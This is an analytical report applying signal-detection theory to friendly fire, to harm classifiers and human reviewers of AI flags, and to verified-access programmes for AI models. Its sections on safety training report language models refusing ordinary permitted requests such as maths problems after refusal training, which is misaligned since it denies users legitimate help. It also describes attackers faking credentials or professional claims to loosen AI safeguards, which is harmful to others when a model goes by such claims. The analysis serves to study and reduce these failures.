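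The results could come from a loss of sensitivity or an excessive change of threshold. In either case, the students shot many more friends than the base rate justified. With a d′ of 4.5 and the best threshold when shooting a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad, they would have shot about 4 percent of friends when enemies were common. If missing an enemy were eight times as bad as shooting a friend, the best threshold would still have led them to shoot only 9 percent.

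### A habit of firing

The students could easily see which way a cap faced, so Wilson and colleagues doubt that the students failed to recognise friends. They think that repeated firing creates a habit, and that the students often could not stop themselves in time when a friend appeared. Students who fired faster also shot more friends, with a correlation of −0.64 between response time and friendly fire.

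Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016), in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, examined how the habit of pressing grows. Students had to press a key when they saw one kind of robot and do nothing when they saw another. The share of pictures that called for a key press was 50, 65, 80 or 95 percent, and the students knew it in advance. Mistaken presses increased faster at the higher shares, and response times seemed to fall most between 65 and 80 percent. At 95 percent, students held back on only about 30 percent of the pictures that called for no press.

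The 28 students in the analysis reported more thoughts about the task as the share rose, and no more thoughts about other things. This counts against the rival explanation that monotony makes people stop paying attention. The researchers concluded that people switch between pressing as soon as anything appears and checking what it is first. When the share is 95 percent, pressing at once is right 19 times out of 20 and is faster than checking. Since the instructions asked for both speed and accuracy, students who skipped the check may have been making a reasonable choice.

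Time pressure can make people less accurate without making them see any less well. *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions* (Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, 2023) uses a model in which evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer or the other. Time pressure reduced the amount of evidence people required, but it did not change how quickly they took in information or which answer they leaned towards at the start. In the simplest version of this model, someone who is right 99 percent of the time would be right 91 percent of the time if they required half as much evidence for either answer. Expecting enemies, by contrast, starts a person closer to the answer "threat" in the model. A soldier who expects enemies and is also in a hurry would be affected in both ways.

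Armies try to counter this by training soldiers in fire discipline, which means taking more time before they fire. But William Helton, who worked on the doorway experiment, pointed out in Scoop that a soldier who reacts too slowly may be shot by an armed enemy.

### Three things people call a base-rate effect

When errors change with the base rate, the cause may be a sensible change of threshold, a poorly judged change of threshold, or a loss of sensitivity, and each needs a different response.

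| What the expectation does | Effect on errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the threshold as far as the base rate and costs justify | More of one error, but a lower total cost | None |
| Moves it too far or too little, or reflects a false base rate | A higher total cost than necessary | Better information or a corrected threshold |
| Makes people check less before acting | More errors than necessary at any threshold | More time, or an incentive to check |

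Adjusting the decision threshold to the expected share of enemies can look alarming even though it reduces the total harm from errors. A soldier who expects mostly enemies and adjusts perfectly will shoot a larger share of the friends they encounter than one who expects few enemies.

An experiment can distinguish the three only if people make enough errors of both types. The doorway task was so easy that the students hardly missed any enemies. Blurring the caps or shortening each appearance would produce more misses and make the estimates of d′ and c more reliable.

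### Simulators, stress and motives

Studies in more realistic simulators have added little direct evidence about expectations. *Developing scenarios that evoke shoot/don't-shoot errors*, a 2021 study of military training scenarios, found that the ratio of hostile to non-hostile people helped predict mistaken shootings, as did the type of scenario and the number of shots fired. In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) put 18 adults through 32 filmed scenarios in a Marine Corps simulator. About 78 percent of the scenarios called for a shot, because the researchers wanted to create a habit of firing. Across all participants, there were about 410 scenarios that included a non-hostile person, and participants shot at one in 74 of them, or 18 percent.

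The odds of such a mistake rose by a factor of 2.85 with each additional non-hostile person. A second bystander is a second person to shoot by mistake, which by itself would roughly double the odds, so this increase does not necessarily contradict the students' results. Biggs and colleagues did not compare sessions with different shares of enemies, so their experiment does not show whether the habit caused the mistakes.

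Several earlier experiments found that stress made people readier to shoot, but *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) did not find this effect. In that study, 79 soldiers had to tell friends from enemies by their camouflage. Each mistake brought an electric shock in one session and only a vibration in the other. The threat of a shock raised the soldiers' heart rates and lowered their confidence, but it had no significant effect on d′ or c. The soldiers reported little anxiety in either session, so the result may not hold for real danger.

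The quality of the evidence mattered much more. Blending the two camouflage patterns raised false alarms from 11–12 percent to 27–29 percent. The soldiers became somewhat less sensitive and more willing to shoot, as if they treated an unclear uniform as a sign of an enemy.

People can also act on a base rate they know is false. Becker, Mortensen and colleagues (2011), in *Signal Detection on the Battlefield*, showed 249 students faces with a letter that marked each one as a friend or an enemy. The letter was visible for only 10 to 50 milliseconds. The researchers told the students that enemies were equally common among Arab and Western faces, among men and women, and among angry and neutral faces, but the students were still more likely to answer "enemy" for Arab, male and angry faces.

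Before the task, some students imagined being ambushed, some imagined taking revenge for an attack on a friend, and the rest imagined visiting a market. A higher score means more readiness to answer "enemy". For angry Western men, the score was 0.27 after the market story but about zero after the other two. For angry Arab men, it was 0.22 after the market story, 0.31 after the ambush story and 0.28 after the revenge story. Students who had imagined the ambush also told friends from enemies more accurately than those who had imagined revenge. The statistical tests treated the faces, not the students, as the sample, so they may overstate how well this difference in accuracy would hold for other people.

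It is unclear whether training reduces such errors. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* reports a small before-and-after comparison in which 7 of 24 trainees fired at an unarmed person before a course and none did afterwards. There was no control group, and the trainees may have learned what to expect from the test. In *A Reasonable Officer*, a study of police, 25 of about 122 participants shot a suspect and then shot a bystander who quickly pointed a phone at them. The odds of a different error, shooting someone who had a knife and was threatening self-harm, rose by 37 percent with each level of training, though officers who seek out more training may differ in other ways.

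### What a classifier learns to expect

If a separate harm classifier has fixed weights and reads each request on its own, it gives a request the same score whether the previous thousand were harmful or harmless. Any expectations built into its scores come from its training data.

The Qwen team noticed this while building a guard model called Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025). It compared a training set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples to one with twice the proportion of safe ones. The extra safe examples made the classifier more permissive, moving some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. The report later calls this classifier the stricter one, which contradicts the first account and is probably a slip.

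On the first account, which theory predicts, doubling the number of safe examples should halve the odds of harm that the classifier assigns to any request. A score of 0.67 would fall to 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, only requests that used to score between 0.5 and 0.67 would change from harmful to safe. The classifier's sensitivity would stay the same. Other researchers have to control for this effect. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for instance, used two harmless examples for every harmful one in all its safety training sets, so that differences between the sets would not distort its comparisons.

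Training can also reduce sensitivity. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, rewrote harmful requests from a training set to make them harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Before safety training, a small Llama model refused 3.6 percent of the rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all the rewritten requests. With harmful examples weighted at 20 percent in training and harmless ones at 80 percent, it still refused 71 percent.

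The model had learned to refuse anything that resembled its harmful examples, including their innocent parts. Xue and colleagues therefore compared two sets of harmless training examples, one with about 22,000 ordinary instructions and the other with only 248 requests that closely matched the harmful ones.

| Llama model's responses | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
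|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With the larger set of harmless examples, the model refused almost everything, whereas it should have become more permissive if only the number of examples mattered. With the matched examples, it answered a few more harmful requests, but its d′ for telling them from maths problems rose from about 0.5 to 3.7. It remained poor at recognising harmless requests that sound harmful, with a d′ of about 1.2. The researchers identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact rates are uncertain, but counting errors could hardly explain such large differences.

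Other developers also use matched examples. Qwen paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its classifier would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) paired requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for propaganda. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals, and the model still refused most of the requests it should have. Raising the threshold alone would normally have let more of those requests through.

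Stock refusals may be the closest parallel to the students' habit of firing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that training on standard refusal statements makes models rely on superficial cues, such as the word "shoot" in a question about where to shoot a good photo. Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals and kept safety about the same. The parallel is loose because the models had learned the wrong cues, while the students knew how to tell friends from enemies but acted too soon.

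A language model that makes its own refusal decisions can also pick up expectations from its context, as the effect of system prompts shows. A long conversation might have a similar effect. A company could test this by placing the same borderline request after twenty harmless requests and after twenty harmful ones, and comparing the refusal rates. To find out whether sensitivity also changed, it would need to repeat the test with many harmful and harmless requests in place of the borderline one.

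### Reviewers who rarely see harm

People who review a classifier's flags face the reverse of the doorway task. In the worked example, only 1 flagged request in 153 is harmful, so reviewers usually clear requests, and a habit of doing so would lead them to miss harmful ones. Research on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, has found a similar problem. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. They may demand more evidence before reporting a target, or give up the search sooner.

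Demanding more evidence can be rational if the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a reviewer can tell harmful flagged requests from harmless ones with a d′ of 3. The reviewer would make the fewest mistakes with c at about 1.7, but would catch only 43 percent of the harmful requests. If a missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false refusals, c should instead be about −0.6. The reviewer would then catch 98 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly uphold 19 percent of the harmless flags. An operator who judges reviewers by their overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss harm.

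Habit may also help explain why Anthropic's software testers refused so few of the dangerous commands hidden among an agent's ordinary ones. But some testers may not have recognised the danger, and the experiment did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared.

An operator could add known harmful requests to the queue so that reviewers see harm more often. If these made up a tenth of the queue and the same reviewer still tried to minimise mistakes, c would fall to about 0.7. The reviewer would catch 78 percent of the harmful requests instead of 43 percent, and would wrongly uphold about 1.3 percent of the harmless flags. This assumes that reviewers adjust to what they see as the theory recommends, which the students in the doorway experiment did not clearly do. The operator could check by counting how many of the added requests each reviewer missed.

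## Signals that can only say "friend"

Since the Second World War, armed forces have fitted their own aircraft, and later some vehicles, with devices that identify them as friendly by answering a coded query. A correct answer is strong evidence of a friend, so prior expectations matter less. The lack of an answer is harder to interpret, because the contact may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose device has failed, as the Tornado's transponder did in 2003. AI companies now have a similar problem, since they verify some users and must decide how to treat everyone else.

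### Queries and maps

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, describe a query system for American ground vehicles. When the gunner presses a button or uses the laser rangefinder, the system sends an encrypted radio message in a narrow beam towards the target. If the target carries a working transponder, it sends back an encrypted answer, and a light comes on in the gunner's sight. Otherwise the gunner hears a message that the target is unknown. The exchange takes less than a second and works between ground vehicles up to 5.5 kilometres apart.

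Simpler markings had worked less well in the Gulf War. Coalition vehicles carried orange panels and infrared beacons, but dust and smoke often hid the panels, and enemy troops could detect some of the beacons.

In position tracking, each friendly vehicle finds its own position by satellite and transmits it, and a network combines the positions into a shared map. The map shows friendly vehicles without anyone having to aim at them, even those behind a hill. However, it depends on the network, and Bryant and Smith put the typical lag at several minutes. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported after the invasion of Iraq that tracking was not true friend-or-foe identification, because the data did not arrive in real time. Up to then, units with the equipment had been involved in no friendly-fire incidents. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence without a count of how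 often those units met friendly forces.

An empty spot on such a map is equivalent to silence. A vehicle there may be an enemy, or a friend whose position report has not arrived.

### The value of silence

Let r be the share of friends that answer a query, and s the share of enemies that manage to produce a friendly answer. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

(1 − s) / (1 − r)

Silence can be weak grounds for firing when few contacts are hostile. If 98 percent of friends answer and no enemy does, silence is 50 times as probable from an enemy as from a friend. But if only 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, the odds that a silent contact is hostile are 50 to 999, so it is still about 95 percent likely to be friendly.

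| Share of friends that answer | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent contact is hostile, if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10 | 1% |
| 98% | 50 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50% |

Suppose that missing an enemy is ten times as bad as firing on a friend. Firing makes sense only if the contact has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being hostile. If 98 percent of friends answer, a silent contact has a 1 in 21 chance of being hostile. Before firing, the gunner would need other evidence that an enemy is at least twice as likely as a friend to produce.

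Civilians make silence even weaker evidence that a contact is hostile. If 100 of the 1,000 contacts are civilian vehicles without transponders, about 119 contacts will be silent: the one enemy, the 100 civilians and 18 friends. Fewer than 1 in 100 silent contacts is hostile. Allies without the right device will also be silent. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that identification technology too secret to share with temporary allies would be of limited use.

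A second query rarely helps, because a transponder without power won't reply to that one either, so the ratio stays close to 50. A fault in the shooter's own equipment is worse, because then no friend appears to reply, and a missing reply no longer helps to tell friend from enemy. The crew of the Gettysburg were in that situation in 2024 without knowing it.

The Office of Technology Assessment expected most shooters to hesitate to fire on a target only because it did not answer a query. It suggested using queries to separate friends from unknowns, then other evidence, such as vehicle type, to find the enemies among the unknowns.

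### When an enemy can imitate a friend

Imitation weakens an answer as evidence much more than it weakens silence. If 1 percent of enemies could produce a friendly answer, the likelihood ratio of silence would fall only from 50 to 49.5. But an answer would no longer prove that a contact is friendly. It would be 98 times as probable from a friend as from an enemy, so if half of all contacts were hostile, about 1 in 99 that answered would be an enemy.

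Armed forces make imitation harder by encrypting the signals and changing the codes often. But a friendly crew that has not loaded the current code cannot answer correctly, so it looks like any other silent contact. If stricter procedures reduced the share of friends that answer from 98 to 90 percent, the likelihood ratio of silence would fall from 50 to 10. A commander who tightens the procedures should therefore tell crews to treat silence as weaker evidence that a contact is hostile.

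### Two tests of perfect and late information

Bryant and Smith tested both kinds of aid with the simulated soldier game from their 2009 study. In the first experiment, 24 volunteers guarded a checkpoint and again had to tell friends from enemies by features such as uniform and weapon. Each volunteer played once without an aid, once with a query device on the rifle that showed a blue light for a friend, and once with a handheld map that showed friends as blue dots.

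The researchers present the average rates only as bar charts. Their printed test statistics depend on how large the differences were, so they allow rough estimates:

| Compared with no aid | Query device | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | About 10 points higher | About 10 points higher |
| False-alarm rate | About 8 points lower | About 8 points lower |
| Sensitivity (d′) | About 2.5 higher | About 1.8 higher |
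| Criterion (c) | Lower | Much lower |

The two aids did not differ significantly in hits, false alarms or d′. The gains in d′ are the least certain of these estimates, because a player who makes no mistakes has an infinite d′ and Bryant and Smith do not describe how they adjusted such scores.

As in the 2009 study, the printed formula and the text give c opposite signs. This time the results fit the text, in which a positive c means readiness to fire, because c rose in the second experiment when false alarms rose sharply and hits barely changed. This report uses the opposite convention, so a positive c means reluctance to fire. On that convention, c was positive for players without an aid, close to zero with the query device, and negative with the map.

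These results show how much a perfect aid can help. The devices never failed and there were no civilians, so a dark light or an empty spot on the map proved that the figure was an enemy. Half the figures were enemies, and the instructions stressed the urgency of stopping them, because players in pilot studies had been too cautious. The experiment therefore does not show how people would interpret a missing signal when most contacts without one are friends. It also did not measure speed, but *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* (Ho, Tombu and colleagues, 2018) later found that tracking helped players engage the enemy faster.

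The second experiment made the map less reliable. Another 24 volunteers played four blocks with the map, and the researchers excluded one of them for poor overall performance. The map was up to date in the first and last blocks but ten seconds late in the second and third. The researchers told players about the delay only before the third block.

Hit rates stayed above 90 percent throughout. The delay raised false alarms by about 18 percentage points (again estimated from the test statistics) and lowered c by about 0.65. The warning made no detectable difference (p = 0.82). Bryant and Smith also found no significant change in d′, but their result is compatible with a fall of about 0.7. Some fall seems likely, because a late map is poorer evidence.

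When a friend is walking, his dot trails ten seconds behind him, and the map is empty where he is. A player who treats an empty spot as proof of an enemy will shoot him. A player who knows about the delay still can't tell from the map where the friend is now, although warned players could have gone back to checking uniforms and weapons. The warned block always came second, so players may also have kept a habit from the block before.

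The late map may even have been worse than no map. Players using it must have shot at least roughly 18 percent of friends, while the chart for the first experiment shows an unaided rate below 16 percent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments had different players and the second had no unaided block.

### Verified users of AI

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has safeguards that block or limit some requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the less restricted form, Mythos, goes to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse.

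The cybersecurity programme also covers some of the company's other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
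| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Individual applicants need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. The company aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Every tier still forbids some uses, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about pathogens faces the same biology safeguards as before.

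OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. The company later added tiers for people who give further proof that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) calls for wide access for defenders that "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers.

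Verification resembles a friendly answer to a query, but it is weaker evidence. A friendly tank is on the right side whatever its crew is doing, while a user with a real name and a real job can still misuse a model. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's programme with the rules that require banks to tie every account to a real identity. Banks still have to monitor identified customers for suspicious payments.

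### What lack of verification should change

The formula for silence also applies to lack of verification. Let r be the share of harmless requests that come from verified users, and s the share of harmful requests that do. If r is 1 percent and s is zero, lack of verification has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, so it is almost no evidence of harm.

The operator should divide β, the likelihood ratio required before refusing, by that ratio. In the worked example, this lowers c by about 0.003. The next table shows how the best threshold for unverified users changes as more users become verified.

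| Share of harmless requests from verified users | Likelihood ratio of no verification | Best c for unverified users | Harmless unverified requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.77 | 1.17% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.18% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.54 | 2.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 6.7% |
| 98% | 50 | −0.54 | 17% |

Because the new programme has 1 percent coverage, it is no reason to treat everyone else more strictly. Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Fable is that such a capable model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. This reason concerns C_M, the harm that a refusal prevents, rather than users' lack of verification, and it would apply equally if nobody could be verified.

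The relevant share, however, is the share of harmless requests on a given subject that come from verified users, not the share of all users who are verified. Hardly anyone who asks for recipes has reason to verify, while many professionals who write exploits might. If half of the harmless requests for exploits came from verified users, an unverified request for one would have a likelihood ratio of 2. An operator should therefore estimate coverage separately for each subject.

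A better argument for stricter treatment is that verification makes a false refusal less harmful, because a defender who can get approval in two days loses less from being refused than one with no other option. If this halved C_F, the loss from a false refusal, the best c would fall by 0.23, nearly 70 times the change that follows from 1 percent coverage. But an amateur or a student who does not qualify for approval would lose as much from a refusal as before.

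### A separate threshold for verified users

Suppose that 1 percent of harmless requests come from verified users, but only 0.01 percent of harmful ones do. A harmless request is then 100 times as likely as a harmful one to come from a verified user. The best c for verified users rises from 0.77 to 2.3, and the classifier refuses only about 7 in 100,000 of their harmless requests. It also stops only 21 percent of their harmful requests, which is acceptable because verified users send so few of them.

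This calculation assumes that a miss is equally bad for both groups, but verified users may have access to more dangerous abilities. If misuse by a verified user were 100 times as bad, the two effects would cancel and the threshold should stay where it was. That is a reason to keep some prohibitions in every tier and give each applicant only the access their work requires.

The weak point is s, the share of harmful requests from verified accounts. Attackers can steal a credential, obtain one under a false identity or work inside an approved company, and they have more reason to try when the threshold for verified accounts is much looser. If s rose to 1 percent in this example, verification would no longer be evidence that a request is benign. The average could also mislead, because the attackers most willing to do this may be the most dangerous.

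Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login method, and users will no longer be able to rely on long-lived access keys, which are valuable to a thief. Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one return to the standard level of access (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Like military codes, these rules make imitation harder but also turn some friends into unknowns, because a researcher can lose the higher level of access for lack of a passkey without having become any more suspicious.

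### People who cannot verify

A looser threshold for verified users gives some defenders better answers without directly making anyone else worse off, since unverified users get the same answers as before. But security firms compete for clients, and a small firm may lose some to a larger one with access to a better model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, since AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

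Applicants need more than a record of good work to qualify. An independent tester can apply only for Defense Access, whatever their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers certified in offensive security. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for exclusion, including an organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI has also tightened its restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

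Some of these criteria are relevant to the risk of misuse. A government that can force a company to hand over its access raises that risk even if the company is honest. But the criteria also exclude people for reasons they cannot change, and being excluded is not evidence that a particular person means harm.

The unfairness would grow if verification became common. In the last row of the table, 98 percent of harmless requests come from verified users, and the best threshold refuses 17 percent of the other harmless requests, even though only about 1 in 200 unverified requests is harmful. The formula counts every false refusal equally, so it doesn't account for the same small group bearing nearly all of them. An operator who thinks this unfair can weight those refusals more heavily or limit how often any group may be refused, but either choice lets through some additional harm.

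Making refusals less damaging avoids part of that trade-off. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can still use its public models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts, and they can reapply after seven days. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes plans to build Mythos into existing defensive products, which could help a hospital's security team even if the hospital never applies.

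### "I'm a doctor"

Many users tell the model what they do for a living. This is much easier to fake than an encrypted answer. If a fifth of legitimate users and a fifth of malicious ones say that they are professionals, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not move the threshold. If malicious users say it more often because they expect it to work, the claim should count slightly against whoever makes it. Once the model starts to accept such claims, attackers have a reason to make them, so a ratio measured before the change may not hold afterwards.

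Giving a user no credit for claiming a profession is different from counting the claim against them. Suppose that 5 percent of harmless users and 20 percent of harmful ones mention a profession. The likelihood ratio is 4, but if only 1 in 10,000 users is harmful, about 2,500 in 2,501 people who mention a profession are still harmless. A real nurse who explains why she is asking should not get a worse answer unless her request was already close to the threshold.

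The details that come with a claim can still be useful. A user who says she is testing her own company's server has made the request more specific, so the model can give help that would be of little use against anyone else's. For access to the less restricted models, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

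## How people use an imperfect aid

An identification aid that sometimes fails can still help if people give its messages roughly the right weight. Researchers call relying on an aid too much misuse and relying on it too little disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, point out that reliance is often a matter of degree rather than a choice between using an aid and ignoring it. People who review a classifier's flags also have to decide how much to rely on each flag, since some will be wrong.

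A single mistake is little evidence of whether a soldier relies on an aid appropriately. A soldier who follows an aid that is right 90 percent of the time will sometimes make mistakes, but might make more by ignoring it. To identify misuse, we need to know how far the aid's message should have moved the soldier's threshold.

### How far a message should move the threshold

Suppose an aid flags a share Hₐ of enemies and a share Fₐ of friends. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of Hₐ / Fₐ, and the absence of a flag has one of (1 − Hₐ) / (1 − Fₐ). As with verification, the user should divide β by the likelihood ratio of the message. The user's criterion should therefore be lower after a flag than without one, by

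c(no flag) − c(flag) = ln{[Hₐ / Fₐ] ÷ [(1 − Hₐ) / (1 − Fₐ)]} / d′

where d′ is the user's own sensitivity. A larger gap than this is misuse, and a smaller one is disuse. The base rate and the costs of errors move both criteria equally, so they drop out. The formula also assumes that the user's errors are independent of the aid's. If fog misleads both, the user should rely on the aid less.

Canadian defence researchers and the University of Toronto developed a measure of reliance because earlier studies had not clearly defined the term. They compare a person's criterion with the best one for the aid in use, as Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)*.

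The next table applies the formula to a user with a d′ of 2, who would be right 84 percent of the time without the aid. In this example, friends and enemies are equally common, both errors are equally bad, and the aid is equally accurate with both.

| Aid is right | Best gap in c | User's errors when the aid is right | User's errors when the aid is wrong | User right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
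| 60% | 0.4 | 11% | 21% | 85% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 6% | 33% | 87% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2% | 54% | 93% |

Even someone who uses the aid perfectly makes more errors when it is wrong. With the best aid, this user is wrong in more than half of the cases the aid gets wrong, but still does much better overall than anyone could without it. The 60 percent aid barely helps this user.

### Camouflaged soldiers on slides

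Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, and had them report whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. The students worked with or without an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. The misuse rate was 27 percent and the disuse rate was 13 percent, and misuse was more common at every level of reliability.

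These figures seem to be the students' error rates when the aid was wrong and when it was right. If so, they do not show that the students relied on it too much, because an ideal user's error rates follow the same pattern in the table. The students apparently paid little attention to how reliable the aid was, which is more revealing. An ideal user's two error rates should be 10 points apart with the worst aid and 52 points apart with the best. Students who relied on all three aids about equally would have relied too much on the worst, too little on the best, or both.

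Other laboratory work suggests that people rely too little on aids, at least on good ones. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence for a "sluggish" strategy, in which people move their criterion in the direction the aid suggests, but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley studied aids that were right 93 percent of the time. Because people often fall short of the ideal, they compared people's performance with seven statistical models of how a person and an aid might combine their judgements.

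### Twelve soldiers on a firing range

A live-fire experiment in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) came much closer to combat. Twelve military police soldiers fired real ammunition at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each round they saw ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage, for three or four seconds each. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light.

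In some rounds, the soldiers could press a switch on the rifle to query the target and hear "friend" or "unknown" through a headset. The perfect version of this aid recognised all five friends. The 60 percent version recognised three and reported the other two as unknown. Both reported every enemy as unknown. Kogler told the soldiers which version they had.

With the perfect aid, the soldiers shot none of the 180 friends they saw. The weaker aid also reduced friendly fire:

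| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Share of "unknown" friends shot, 60% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 10% | 22 of 60 (37%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 2% | 41 of 60 (68%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The last column assumes that soldiers never shot a target after hearing "friend". This is probably true, because no soldier with the weaker aid shot more than two friends in a round.

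Kogler attributes the friendly fire in the dark to misuse, arguing that soldiers who could hardly see relied on the aid and shot friends it had failed to recognise. But they shot almost the same share of friends in the dark without any aid. Across all three levels of light, they shot 53 percent of the friends that the weaker aid reported as unknown, compared with 46 percent of friends when they had no aid.

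Some increase was justified. With this aid, "unknown" was 2.5 times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, so the soldiers should have been readier to shoot after hearing it. Judging from their pooled hit and false-alarm rates, c seems to have fallen by about 0.1, when in theory it should have fallen by about 0.8. The estimate is rough, partly because some soldiers may have missed enemies for lack of time. Still, the soldiers seem to have relied on "unknown" too little (disuse) rather than too much (misuse).

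The proportion of enemies matters here too. In each round, the aid answered "unknown" for ten enemies and two friends, so a soldier who shot at all of them would have been right five times out of six. On a battlefield with mostly friends, the same habit would kill many friends.

The aid did not slow the soldiers down. They took 3.3 seconds on average to fire at an enemy with it and 3.4 seconds without it, even though the query alone took 1.9 seconds. They also missed no more enemies with the aid than without it. In full light, they reported giving about half the weight to their own eyes even when they knew the aid was perfect.

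### Telling people how reliable the aid is

An experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, which Bryant summarises, suggests that soldiers should know how often the aid fails. People had trouble estimating a simulated aid's reliability for themselves. Their reliance on the aid was related to their trust in it, but not closely related to their beliefs about its reliability. Telling them the true reliability led to more appropriate trust and reliance.

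In a second experiment, changing how people activated the aid and how it presented its answer affected their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways of displaying reliability on the aid. People told friends from enemies better when the display was a symbol that dimmed and degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity.

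An aid's reliability is not a complete description of it, because a designer can trade false alarms for misses by moving the threshold. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people, recruited from a university and mostly students, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine. An aid with a d′ of about 2 marked suspicious areas, and the researchers set its threshold at two levels:

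| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged | 78% | 90% |
| Empty images flagged | 12% | 24% |
| Images classified correctly | 83% | 83% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Lowering the threshold made a flag weaker evidence of a mine and made no flag stronger evidence that there was none. An ideal user would adjust to both changes and report mines about as often as before. The half of participants who knew the false-alarm rate came close to this, with a criterion of 1.12 at the higher threshold and 1.09 at the lower one. Among those who did not know the rate, the criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, so they had partly followed the aid's shift toward reporting mines more readily.

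Knowing the false-alarm rate did not make people more accurate. On average they were right 81 or 82 percent of the time with the aid, compared with 70 percent in a first block without it and 84 percent in a second. The aid alone was right 83 percent of the time. If people's errors had been independent of the aid's, those who were right 84 percent of the time alone should have reached about 90 percent with it. A person and an aid looking at the same blurred image will surely make some of the same mistakes, often enough to reduce the gain, but that does not explain why there was none.

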